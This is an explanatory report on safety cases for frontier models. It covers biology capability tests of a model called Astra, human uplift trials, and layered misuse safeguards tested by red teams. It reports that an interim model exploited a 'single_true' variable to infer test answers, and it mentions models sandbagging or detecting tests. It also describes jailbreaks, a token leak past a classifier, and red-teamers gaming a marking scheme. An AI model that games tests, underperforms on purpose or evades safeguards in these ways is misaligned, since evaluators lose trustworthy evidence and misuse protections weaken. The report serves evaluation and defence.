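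None of this proves that a novice with Astra could make a weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found that a model sometimes gave expert-level instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, but confirmed a material benefit to non-experts only for radiological ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* also acknowledges that benchmarks built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work. Failing a test that is easier than the real task is much stronger evidence of inability than passing it is of ability. At the High level, OpenAI acts on a pass even though it is weak evidence, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

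The same results also suggest that a developer should not assume that tasks that are harder for people will be harder for a model. The experts found the unpublished protocols much harder than the published ones, with an 80th percentile score of 36.4% against 54%, but Astra did better on the unpublished ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests had different questions and different experts.

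### The claim that Astra is below Critical

For the Critical level, OpenAI named creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as important obstacles, and it tested design. In each of four tests, the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments that scientists had already carried out:

| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Best Astra score |
|---|---|---|---|
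| How well altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to the human protein SHP2 affect its function | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily bat coronaviruses enter cells through receptors from various mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses of bacteria evolve alongside plasmids, small rings of DNA | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

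The first two scores come from Astra, and the last two come from a helpful-only version that OpenAI trained to answer every request. That version did slightly better than Astra on those two tests. Three of the tests use unpublished laboratory data. The AAV test is an older one that the company Dyno Therapeutics developed and OpenAI kept.

The distances to the thresholds are hard to compare. On the AAV test, a score of 1 means that every variant was ranked correctly. A simple method built on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra's score is about three-quarters of the way from there to the threshold. On the SHP2 test, a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and Astra's score is two-thirds of the way from 0 to the threshold.

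The mutation test measures how low a probability the model assigned to mutations that later appeared. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, as is usual, a score of 9.40 means that the model gave a typical mutation a probability of about 1 in 12,000. Astra's score of 12.58 means about 1 in 290,000, which is 24 times lower.

OpenAI set these thresholds largely by opinion. For three of them it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the AAV test it took guidance from experts inside and outside the company. It calls all four preliminary and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. Researchers can check the 36.4% threshold for unpublished protocols by giving the questions to more biologists, but there is no comparable way to check that a model scoring 0.60 on SHP2 could help an expert design a dangerous pathogen and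 that one scoring 0.59 could not. OpenAI uses these tests because good predictions reduce trial and error in the laboratory. That benefit grows gradually as predictions improve, so a model below the threshold may already spare an expert some experiments.

Gupta and colleagues argue that testers should set their criteria in advance. A reviewer should ask OpenAI whether it set the three new thresholds before it saw Astra's scores, and how the four results combine. If designing a new pathogen requires good performance on every test, failing one is enough to show that the model can't do it. If each test covers a different route, the model has to fail all four to show this. Astra failed all four, so the question made no difference in September, but it will once a model passes one.

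The four tests also leave much of the Critical level uncovered. Predicting experimental results is only part of designing a pathogen, and none of the tests measures whether a model can think of a new threat or do the engineering alone. OpenAI added some evidence on both in its November report on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a helpful-only version and judged it weak at combining known concepts creatively. But they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, while the Critical level concerns help for experts. In another exercise, the model attempted weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for that task.

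SecureBio's results give more cause for caution, because a model that predicts biology poorly by itself may still be able to build a tool that predicts it well. SecureBio asked AI agents to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two versions of Astra that SecureBio tested were also the first models to produce usable protein designs within its limits on time and computing power.

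Taken together, the evidence makes it plausible that Astra is below the Critical level, but it does not come close to proving that Astra could not give an expert dangerous help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, similarly doubted that Astra's successor belonged at the Critical level, but was not very confident.

### How the tests can mislead

An inability argument depends on low scores, so the most dangerous errors are those that make a model look weaker than it is. The most obvious is poor elicitation, or failing to draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do, because more prompting, longer runs, further training or better supporting software might reveal more. The safety case needs an upper bound, which testing alone cannot provide, so the developer also has to argue that a determined user would not get much further than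 the testers did.

Further training is one way to find out how much capability earlier tests missed. When OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model further for the life sciences, the resulting model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, outperformed the original on useful biological work but stayed below Critical. Training a model not to refuse requests is less informative, because it does not guarantee the model's best performance. On the SHP2 test, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI sensibly used the higher score.

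Outsiders can judge how well a developer elicited a model's capabilities only if the developer describes how it did so. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 against a common list of reporting criteria, and recommended more openness where reporting was still limited. A model may also detect that it is being tested, or underperform on purpose.

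Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. On OpenAI's 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers and 6 errors. There are three ways to turn these into a score:

- Counting refusals as wrong gives 38 out of 60, or 63%, well below the 80% threshold.
- Leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%.
- Counting them as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%.

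A developer who reported only the first figure would be presenting refusals as a lack of knowledge. SecureBio leaves refusals out, which works well when there are few of them. When it tested an unreleased model in April 2026, SecureBio noted that two other models refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some sets. If a model refuses 90% of the questions, its score depends on the 10% it answered, which may be the easy ones. For an inability argument, counting refusals as correct is the safest of the three methods, because a model that still falls short has done so under the most generous marking.

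Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. It occurs when test questions or their answers were in the training data, so the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. If a model fails despite contamination, the case for inability is stronger. The danger is that a developer will dismiss a high score as memorization. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on one cyber benchmark, and it responded well by building a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. In biology, OpenAI avoids the problem on SHP2 by using unpublished measurements and excluding well-studied variants from the scored questions.

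A test can also contain clues to its own answers. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has now retired, the model was given five similar candidates and had to identify which ones bound to a target. Exactly one always did, but the test was not meant to reveal this. OpenAI read transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true".

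If the model may name one or more of five candidates, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. The clue that only one candidate is correct raises this to 20%, which is two-thirds of OpenAI's 30% threshold, without any knowledge of biology.

The released Astra's score of 0.0% on that test may not be solid evidence that it knows nothing useful about protein binding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, described laboratory tests of proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to bind to chosen targets. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that 35 of the 322 designs showed signs of binding, though specialist tools still handled key steps. GPT-6.2 was a newer model and the task was different, but a developer who had argued from the 0.0% score that its models could not help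 with binding proteins would have had to withdraw the argument within three months.

OpenAI retired another test, on designing DNA, because it used a second AI model to mark the answers. A high score might have meant only that the tested model had learned to copy the marker's mistakes. The replacement tests compare predictions with the results of real experiments.

Even a good test becomes saturated once models score near the top, meaning that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests at the High level are saturated or close to it. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that models matched and then passed human experts on several biology benchmarks in two years. A developer can write harder tests, but then loses the record of earlier scores that would show how fast models are improving.

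### When the argument expires, and how much margin it needs

An inability argument can stop holding with little warning. In June 2026, OpenAI gave a limited set of trusted organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated below Critical for cyberattack because in tests the model could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by itself. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra and rated it Critical.

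Progress in biology has been less regular. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the SHP2 score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, while the AAV score barely changed, from 0.529 to 0.528. Two more gains of the same size on SHP2 would reach the threshold. Mowshowitz read the results for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as small net progress on the Critical tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes and no distinct jump, with a gain of about three points on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer therefore cannot set an expiry date by extrapolating from past scores, and has to test each new model.

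A margin below the threshold allows for improvement after release, because users will find better prompts and build better tools around the model even if the developer does not update it. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds for this reason but do not say how conservative. The margin would have to exceed the sum of the variation between test runs, the improvement that users might achieve before the safety case expires, and the possible error in the threshold itself.

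On the SHP2 test, Astra's margin is 0.20. Its two versions differed by 0.05, which gives a rough idea of the variation. If better tools and prompts added 0.10 over the life of the safety case, as much as the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, only 0.05 of the margin would remain after allowing for both, to cover any error in a threshold based on expert opinion. On the AAV test, the whole margin is only 0.072, so an improvement of 0.10 would put Astra past the threshold even if the threshold were exactly right.

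A developer can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Before release, it could give a second team several more weeks, better tools and permission to retrain the model, and see how far the score rises. It could also publish the range of thresholds that its experts proposed and use the strictest reasonable one. For example, if 14 experts had proposed thresholds for SHP2 from 0.45 to 0.75 (an invented range), a score of 0.40 would be only 0.05 below the strictest. When the margin is that small, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did at the High level before it had proof that novices would benefit.

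## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

A developer who cannot show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge can still test whether people do any better with the model's help. Tests of the model alone cannot show this, because a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, or may do just as well with a search engine.

Testing a model alone can underestimate or overestimate what people can do with it. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent attack a practice company network by itself. The agent found 22 weaknesses but never got from the public-facing part of the network to the internal part. However, 13 of 20 experienced people who worked with the same AI reached the internal part, compared with 3 of 20 who worked without it. Testing only the agent would have given a developer misleading evidence for an inability argument. *LLM Novice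 Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so the models' own scores overstated what a novice could do with them.

### How a trial isolates the model's effect

Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it, and the standard way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and randomly assign each one to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model, so the two groups differ in talent and motivation only by chance. Everyone then attempts the same task, a safe stand-in that requires some of the skills an attacker would need. As in tests of the model alone, the researchers usually switch the safeguards off.

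The people marking the results should not know which group each participant was in. After the largest laboratory trial (described below), the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because the original was unrealistic with the supplies they had provided. If they had known who was in which group, readers could suspect them of choosing a mark that gave the result they wanted.

The task also has to be the right difficulty. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, advise choosing a task that hardly anyone in the internet group can finish, since a model cannot help people who would have succeeded anyway. But if hardly anyone finishes it even with the model, the trial has too few successes to compare.

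### Planning an attack on paper

In the cheapest trials, participants write a plan. In 2024, RAND ran such a trial with 15 teams, and OpenAI ran one with 100 people, half experts and half students. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of past trials, neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, according to the model's system card. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with only internet access averaged 25% ± 13% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reports as a 2.53-fold uplift. The uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70-fold. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure. In July 2025,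 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with a trial of this kind.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit and applied stronger safeguards. That was the right judgment with groups this small. If ± 13% marks a 95% interval, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 4.4.

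The upper figure of five times was less useful because no model could have reached it. The internet group scored 25%, so even if every person with Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only four times. A ratio depends heavily on how well the control group does, so a developer should check before the trial that its danger level can be reached.

Anthropic says written plans are a much weaker proxy than real work because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. Testing hands-on skill requires a laboratory.

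### At the laboratory bench

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group finished the three-day procedure. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three in the internet group and four in the AI group, and chemical analysis confirmed the protein for two and three of them, respectively.

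Ten people are too few to establish that the AI tripled first-attempt success, as the result suggests. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without the AI, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which narrows any gap between the groups. The pilot was more informative about how people use the tools. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

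*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025, with funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones.

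The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial estimated a 1.42-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the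 main result, but it uses far more of the data.

### How "no significant uplift" can hide a doubling

Imagine a trial with 75 people in each group, in which 5% succeed with the internet alone and 10% with the model. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 75) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed difference, from about −3 to +13 points. Because it includes zero, the researchers would report no significant uplift, even though twice as many people succeeded with the model. If 5% and 10% were the true success rates, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group.

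Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 12% and 27%. Trial participants did far worse than forecast, both with and without AI. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

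A significance test checks whether the data show uplift. In a safety case, the developer has to show that uplift is small, so the developer should set the largest acceptable uplift in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. In the invented trial, the upper end of the interval is 13 percentage points above a base of 5%, more than triple that rate, so the model would fail almost any sensible limit. Hong and colleagues' upper end of 2.62 is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic used for its planning trial, but a developer who had set the limit at two could not claim to have met it. Ruling out a doubling from a base of 5% takes about 300 people per group, even if the model does not help at all.

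A small trial is enough to detect a large effect. In Yu and colleagues' study, 65% of people with AI and 15% of those without it reached the internal network. With only 20 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for this 50-point difference runs from 24 to 76 points, which excludes zero.

### Stronger effects at the computer

The closest equivalent for cyberattack is a study by Yu and colleagues. They paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model. After eight hours, the people with AI had found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for those without, and they outscored their counterparts in 18 of the 20 pairs. However, the highest individual score came from someone working without AI. Because the participants already knew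 how to attack a network, the result supports claims about how much AI helps skilled attackers but provides little evidence about novices.

In biology, too, the large effects come from work done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. Models helped novices on seven of the eight tests. On the other, which involved designing a virus, novices with and without models did about equally well. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that test, so models could not help by finding it.

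AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

A person who can write a good protocol may still be unable to carry it out. The gap between these results and Hong and colleagues' is consistent with that, but the studies also differed in tasks, participants and time limits, so the gap does not measure how much hands-on skill matters.

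### What the trials leave out

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home, whereas an attacker might spend a year on a weapon. Nobody knows whether more time would have let the AI group turn its lead on the early steps into finished work or let the internet group catch up.

Paid volunteers also have less reason to persist than someone bent on mass murder. In the AI group, 40% never showed the model a picture of their work, although the models could read images. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using a larger AI group when the imagined attacker is more determined. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the trial has a chance of observing a success that occurs about 1% of the time.

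Attackers may work in teams and divide the labour, while participants in the laboratory trials worked separately. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting notice. The trial did not test whether a model would help with that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Researchers can grade plans for producing and releasing an actual weapon, but they cannot ethically have anyone attempt it.

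Trials with novices also provide almost no evidence about how much a model helps experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. It also describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. OpenAI's Critical level in biology concerns help for experts, so a developer cannot use Hong and colleagues' result to argue that a model is below it.

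Finally, trial results become outdated as new models are released. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, but the models they tested were from the previous summer, and two newer models had come out before the eight-week trial ended. A developer preparing to release a model in December 2026 has to argue from a trial of systems several generations old, or run its own trial and delay the release by months.

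### From a result to a decision

Even a well-run trial does not establish how much uplift is too much. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, proposed settling this before the study begins, with threshold exceedance criteria that define who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope, and what result counts as material uplift.

A trial of this method on an unreleased model had 527 participants plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those planning chemical or biological attacks had to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant science but not completed a degree in it. One group planned without the model, one planned with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Experts who did not know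 which plans had involved the model graded each stage for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

The model gives material uplift if at least one of these grades improves by at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons, and the improvement is statistically significant after correcting for testing many grades at once. The full framework adds three criteria: whether the model teaches at an expert's level, whether it gives practical technical instructions, and whether the resulting plans are reliable enough. For reliability, the experts' estimate of the chance of delivering the weapon must exceed a figure drawn from past plots.

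| Type of attack | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery, plans made with the model | Figure from past plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (theft and smuggling of material) | No | 8% | 17% |

Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters after the radiological result, and a retest put it below the thresholds.

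The rule has two weaknesses as evidence for safety. A model fails only if the study proves uplift, so a small or noisy study tends to produce a pass. With 35 to 49 people in each group and a correction for many grades, a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. The reliability criterion also sets the highest threshold where past attackers succeeded most often. Chemical plots have led to the use of a chemical agent 55% of the time, so a model could raise a novice's chance of delivery from 10% to 50% and still stay below the threshold. A developer could keep the blind grading and the criteria set in advance but reverse the test, so that the model passes only if the data rule out a 10% improvement.

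### What weak results mean

Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work. A reassuring interpretation is that knowledge tests exaggerate the danger, because the obstacle for novices is doing the laboratory work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

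The opposing side points to how fast the models are improving. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers must either show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger protections.

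A more knowledgeable model would help little if people failed in the laboratory because they lacked hands-on skill. But more than half the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it takes such skill. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person pilot in which everyone, with or without AI, did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks. In Hong and colleagues' trial, assembling DNA was much harder than expected, and on that task the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Later models may not make these errors of knowledge and reasoning, so the weak result is better evidence about the models of 2025 than about their successors.

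The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. It also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

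The weak results are a fair reason for a government to hesitate before restricting a whole industry. But the developer of a new model has to show that it is safe, and an inconclusive trial of older models does not show that. Until a trial of a comparable model puts the upper end of the interval for uplift below a limit set in advance, the developer should assume that the uplift is real and base the safety case on safeguards.

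## Building the safeguards and testing them against attack

To make a safeguard argument, a developer has to show how much skill, time and money it takes to get past all of a model's protections. Developers find this out mostly by paying people to try to get past them.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer with a fairly typical set of safeguards. If a novice opens an account and asks for help with a weapon, the safeguards come into play in roughly this order:

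| Layer | What it does | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Ties the account to a real person, so that a banned user cannot easily return | Time and money needed to open another account |
| Input classifier | A separate AI model reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful | Share of harmful requests it misses |
| Refusal training | The main model declines to answer | Share of harmful requests it answers |
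| Output classifier | Another AI model reads the answer, along with the request, and blocks it if it looks harmful | Share of harmful answers it misses |
| Account review | Staff examine the most serious incidents and report some users to the police | Share of attackers caught, and how soon |
| Ban | Closes the account after repeated suspicious requests | Number of attempts before the ban |
| Patching | The developer retrains the models on newly discovered attacks | Time from discovery to repair |

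The classifiers have to be fast because users are waiting for a response. Developers can also search stored conversations with slower, more powerful models, which may detect attacks the fast ones missed.

As an earlier safeguard, some developers remove dangerous material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that much of this material is also useful for vaccine research and network defence, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

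Trusted access relaxes the safeguards for vetted users. Before Anthropic exempts an organisation from its classifiers, for example, it checks that the organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and protects its own systems. An attacker could still pass the vetting or steal a vetted customer's credentials, so the developer has to keep watching these accounts too.

### Why the layers have to fail independently

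A developer can multiply the failure rates of its safeguard layers only if the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through one in 1,000. If every attack that gets past one layer also gets past the other two, one in ten gets through. Attackers push the rate towards one in ten, because they drop attacks that are blocked and build on those that work. The developer therefore needs to know, for each layer, what share it stops of the attacks that got past the layers before it.

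*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of classifiers that Anthropic had trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers ran a sample of red-team prompts against versions of a model with increasing protection. The helpful-only version, which had no safeguards, gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three in four of those that remained. The rate for the helpful-only version was probably so low because many red-teamers had reworded the questions so heavily that they changed the meaning.

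Layers that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared ordinary classifiers with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. On red-team attempts, the classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers. But all these detectors learned from the same kind of data, so they may all miss any dangerous topic that the data left out.

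An error in the software that connects the layers can also defeat them all at once. A red-teamer in Sharma and colleagues' study seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system went on sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) to the user. Testing only the classifier would have missed this, so it is worth testing the layers together as well as separately.

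### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a procedure for this work. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises it in five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them. It also names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
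2. **Write a safeguards plan.** The plan covers system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful output; access safeguards, which keep attackers from using the system at all; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others working over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it, or at least assess it.
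4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong on release day.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a redacted version.

The procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model, so a safety case needs separate evidence for that. It also does not specify how much resistance is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* later described choosing which measurements to take, and what threshold to set for a given level of risk, as the key remaining challenge. Clymer and colleagues address this by measuring the hours an attacker needs and using them as an input to a risk model.

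### Designing a red team whose failure means something

A red team may fail to break the safeguards because they are strong or because the team is weak. Most of the work of designing the test goes into ruling out a weak team.

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than the attackers in the threat model. The developer they describe hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, and also runs a public bounty to bring in people with other ideas. The red team can use anything a real attacker could, including other AI models and a cash budget, and knows at least as much as an attacker would about how the safeguards work. During deployment, it may also buy jailbreaks on black markets.

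Pay has to reward success, so the contractors receive a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers. No contractor should own shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the model passes. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid out about $95,000 in total. Participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours, so they earned about $20 an hour on average. Skilled security testers can usually earn far more, so the best may not have taken part. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the maximum to $35,000 and shifted money from partial successes to complete ones.

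Red-teamers also need enough time. Clymer and colleagues let some of them search for months and keep the programme going after release. Red-teamers who keep getting banned would lose much of that time to opening new accounts. The solution is to leave their accounts open, tell them whenever they would have been banned, and add a penalty to their recorded hours for the time a new account would take. A separate team measures that time, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team may not use.

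The questions that red-teamers try to get answered should come from the threat model. Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers ten questions about weapons. Only four reports contained a good answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. A developer who picked only hard questions would make the same safeguards look several times stronger. If testers use harmless substitute questions, somebody has to check that the answers are no harder to extract than answers to the real ones.

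### Grading an answer against the unprotected model

A jailbreak that produces vague or wrong answers is not much use to an attacker, so Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model gives).

Sharma and colleagues put this into practice with marking schemes. For each question, they listed the key details that a helpful-only model's answers usually contained. An AI grader then counted how many of those details appeared in the red-teamer's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average score.

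None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report passed more than five. So the safeguards could still leak substantial information even though no one found a universal jailbreak, and that information might be enough for an attacker who can find the other answers in a library.

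The grading also has errors. In most of the highest-scoring reports, red-teamers had exploited the marking scheme more than they had beaten the classifiers, for example with long answers that collected points without being very useful. That makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. But red-teamers were paid as soon as they reached the pass mark, so their scores do not show how good the answers could have become with more work.

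Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they degrade a model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Each question has four choices, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but a model that scores 49% still has considerable scientific ability. A developer therefore cannot assume that the next jailbreak will degrade the model's answers as much as the last one did.

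### Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the first full safeguard argument a developer published for a real product. AI Safety Level 3 was Anthropic's name for the stronger safeguards against weapons misuse that it applied to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's policy required safeguards robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company interprets this to mean it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It does not give a figure for the risk or claim to block every path.

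It assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The main danger is then a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online. Anthropic also considers six other routes:

- The attacker discovers a jailbreak alone.
- The attacker gets a secret jailbreak from someone else, for instance on the black market.
- The attacker abuses a trusted user's exemption.
- The attacker steals the model.
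- Someone else steals it and passes it around.
- The attacker learns enough from innocent-looking questions.

It rates all six as unlikely. For the main route, it estimates that highly effective public jailbreaks will be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

One day in ten is about 36 days a year. An attacker who needed steady advice for months would keep losing access, but one who had prepared a list could ask dozens of questions in a single afternoon while a jailbreak worked. Anthropic thinks sustained advice would help an attacker far more, but says it cannot be confident how likely the quicker approach is. The argument therefore depends heavily on the threat model, whose details Anthropic kept internal.

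The main evidence comes from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. So universal jailbreaks existed, but finding them took skilled people about a week of full-time work.

Those were earlier classifiers, however. The ones Anthropic planned to release were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might have been weaker. To compare them, Anthropic ran both kinds on stored attacks from an earlier bounty. The new system blocked 98.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because those attacks were aimed at an older system, and attackers would adapt to the new one.

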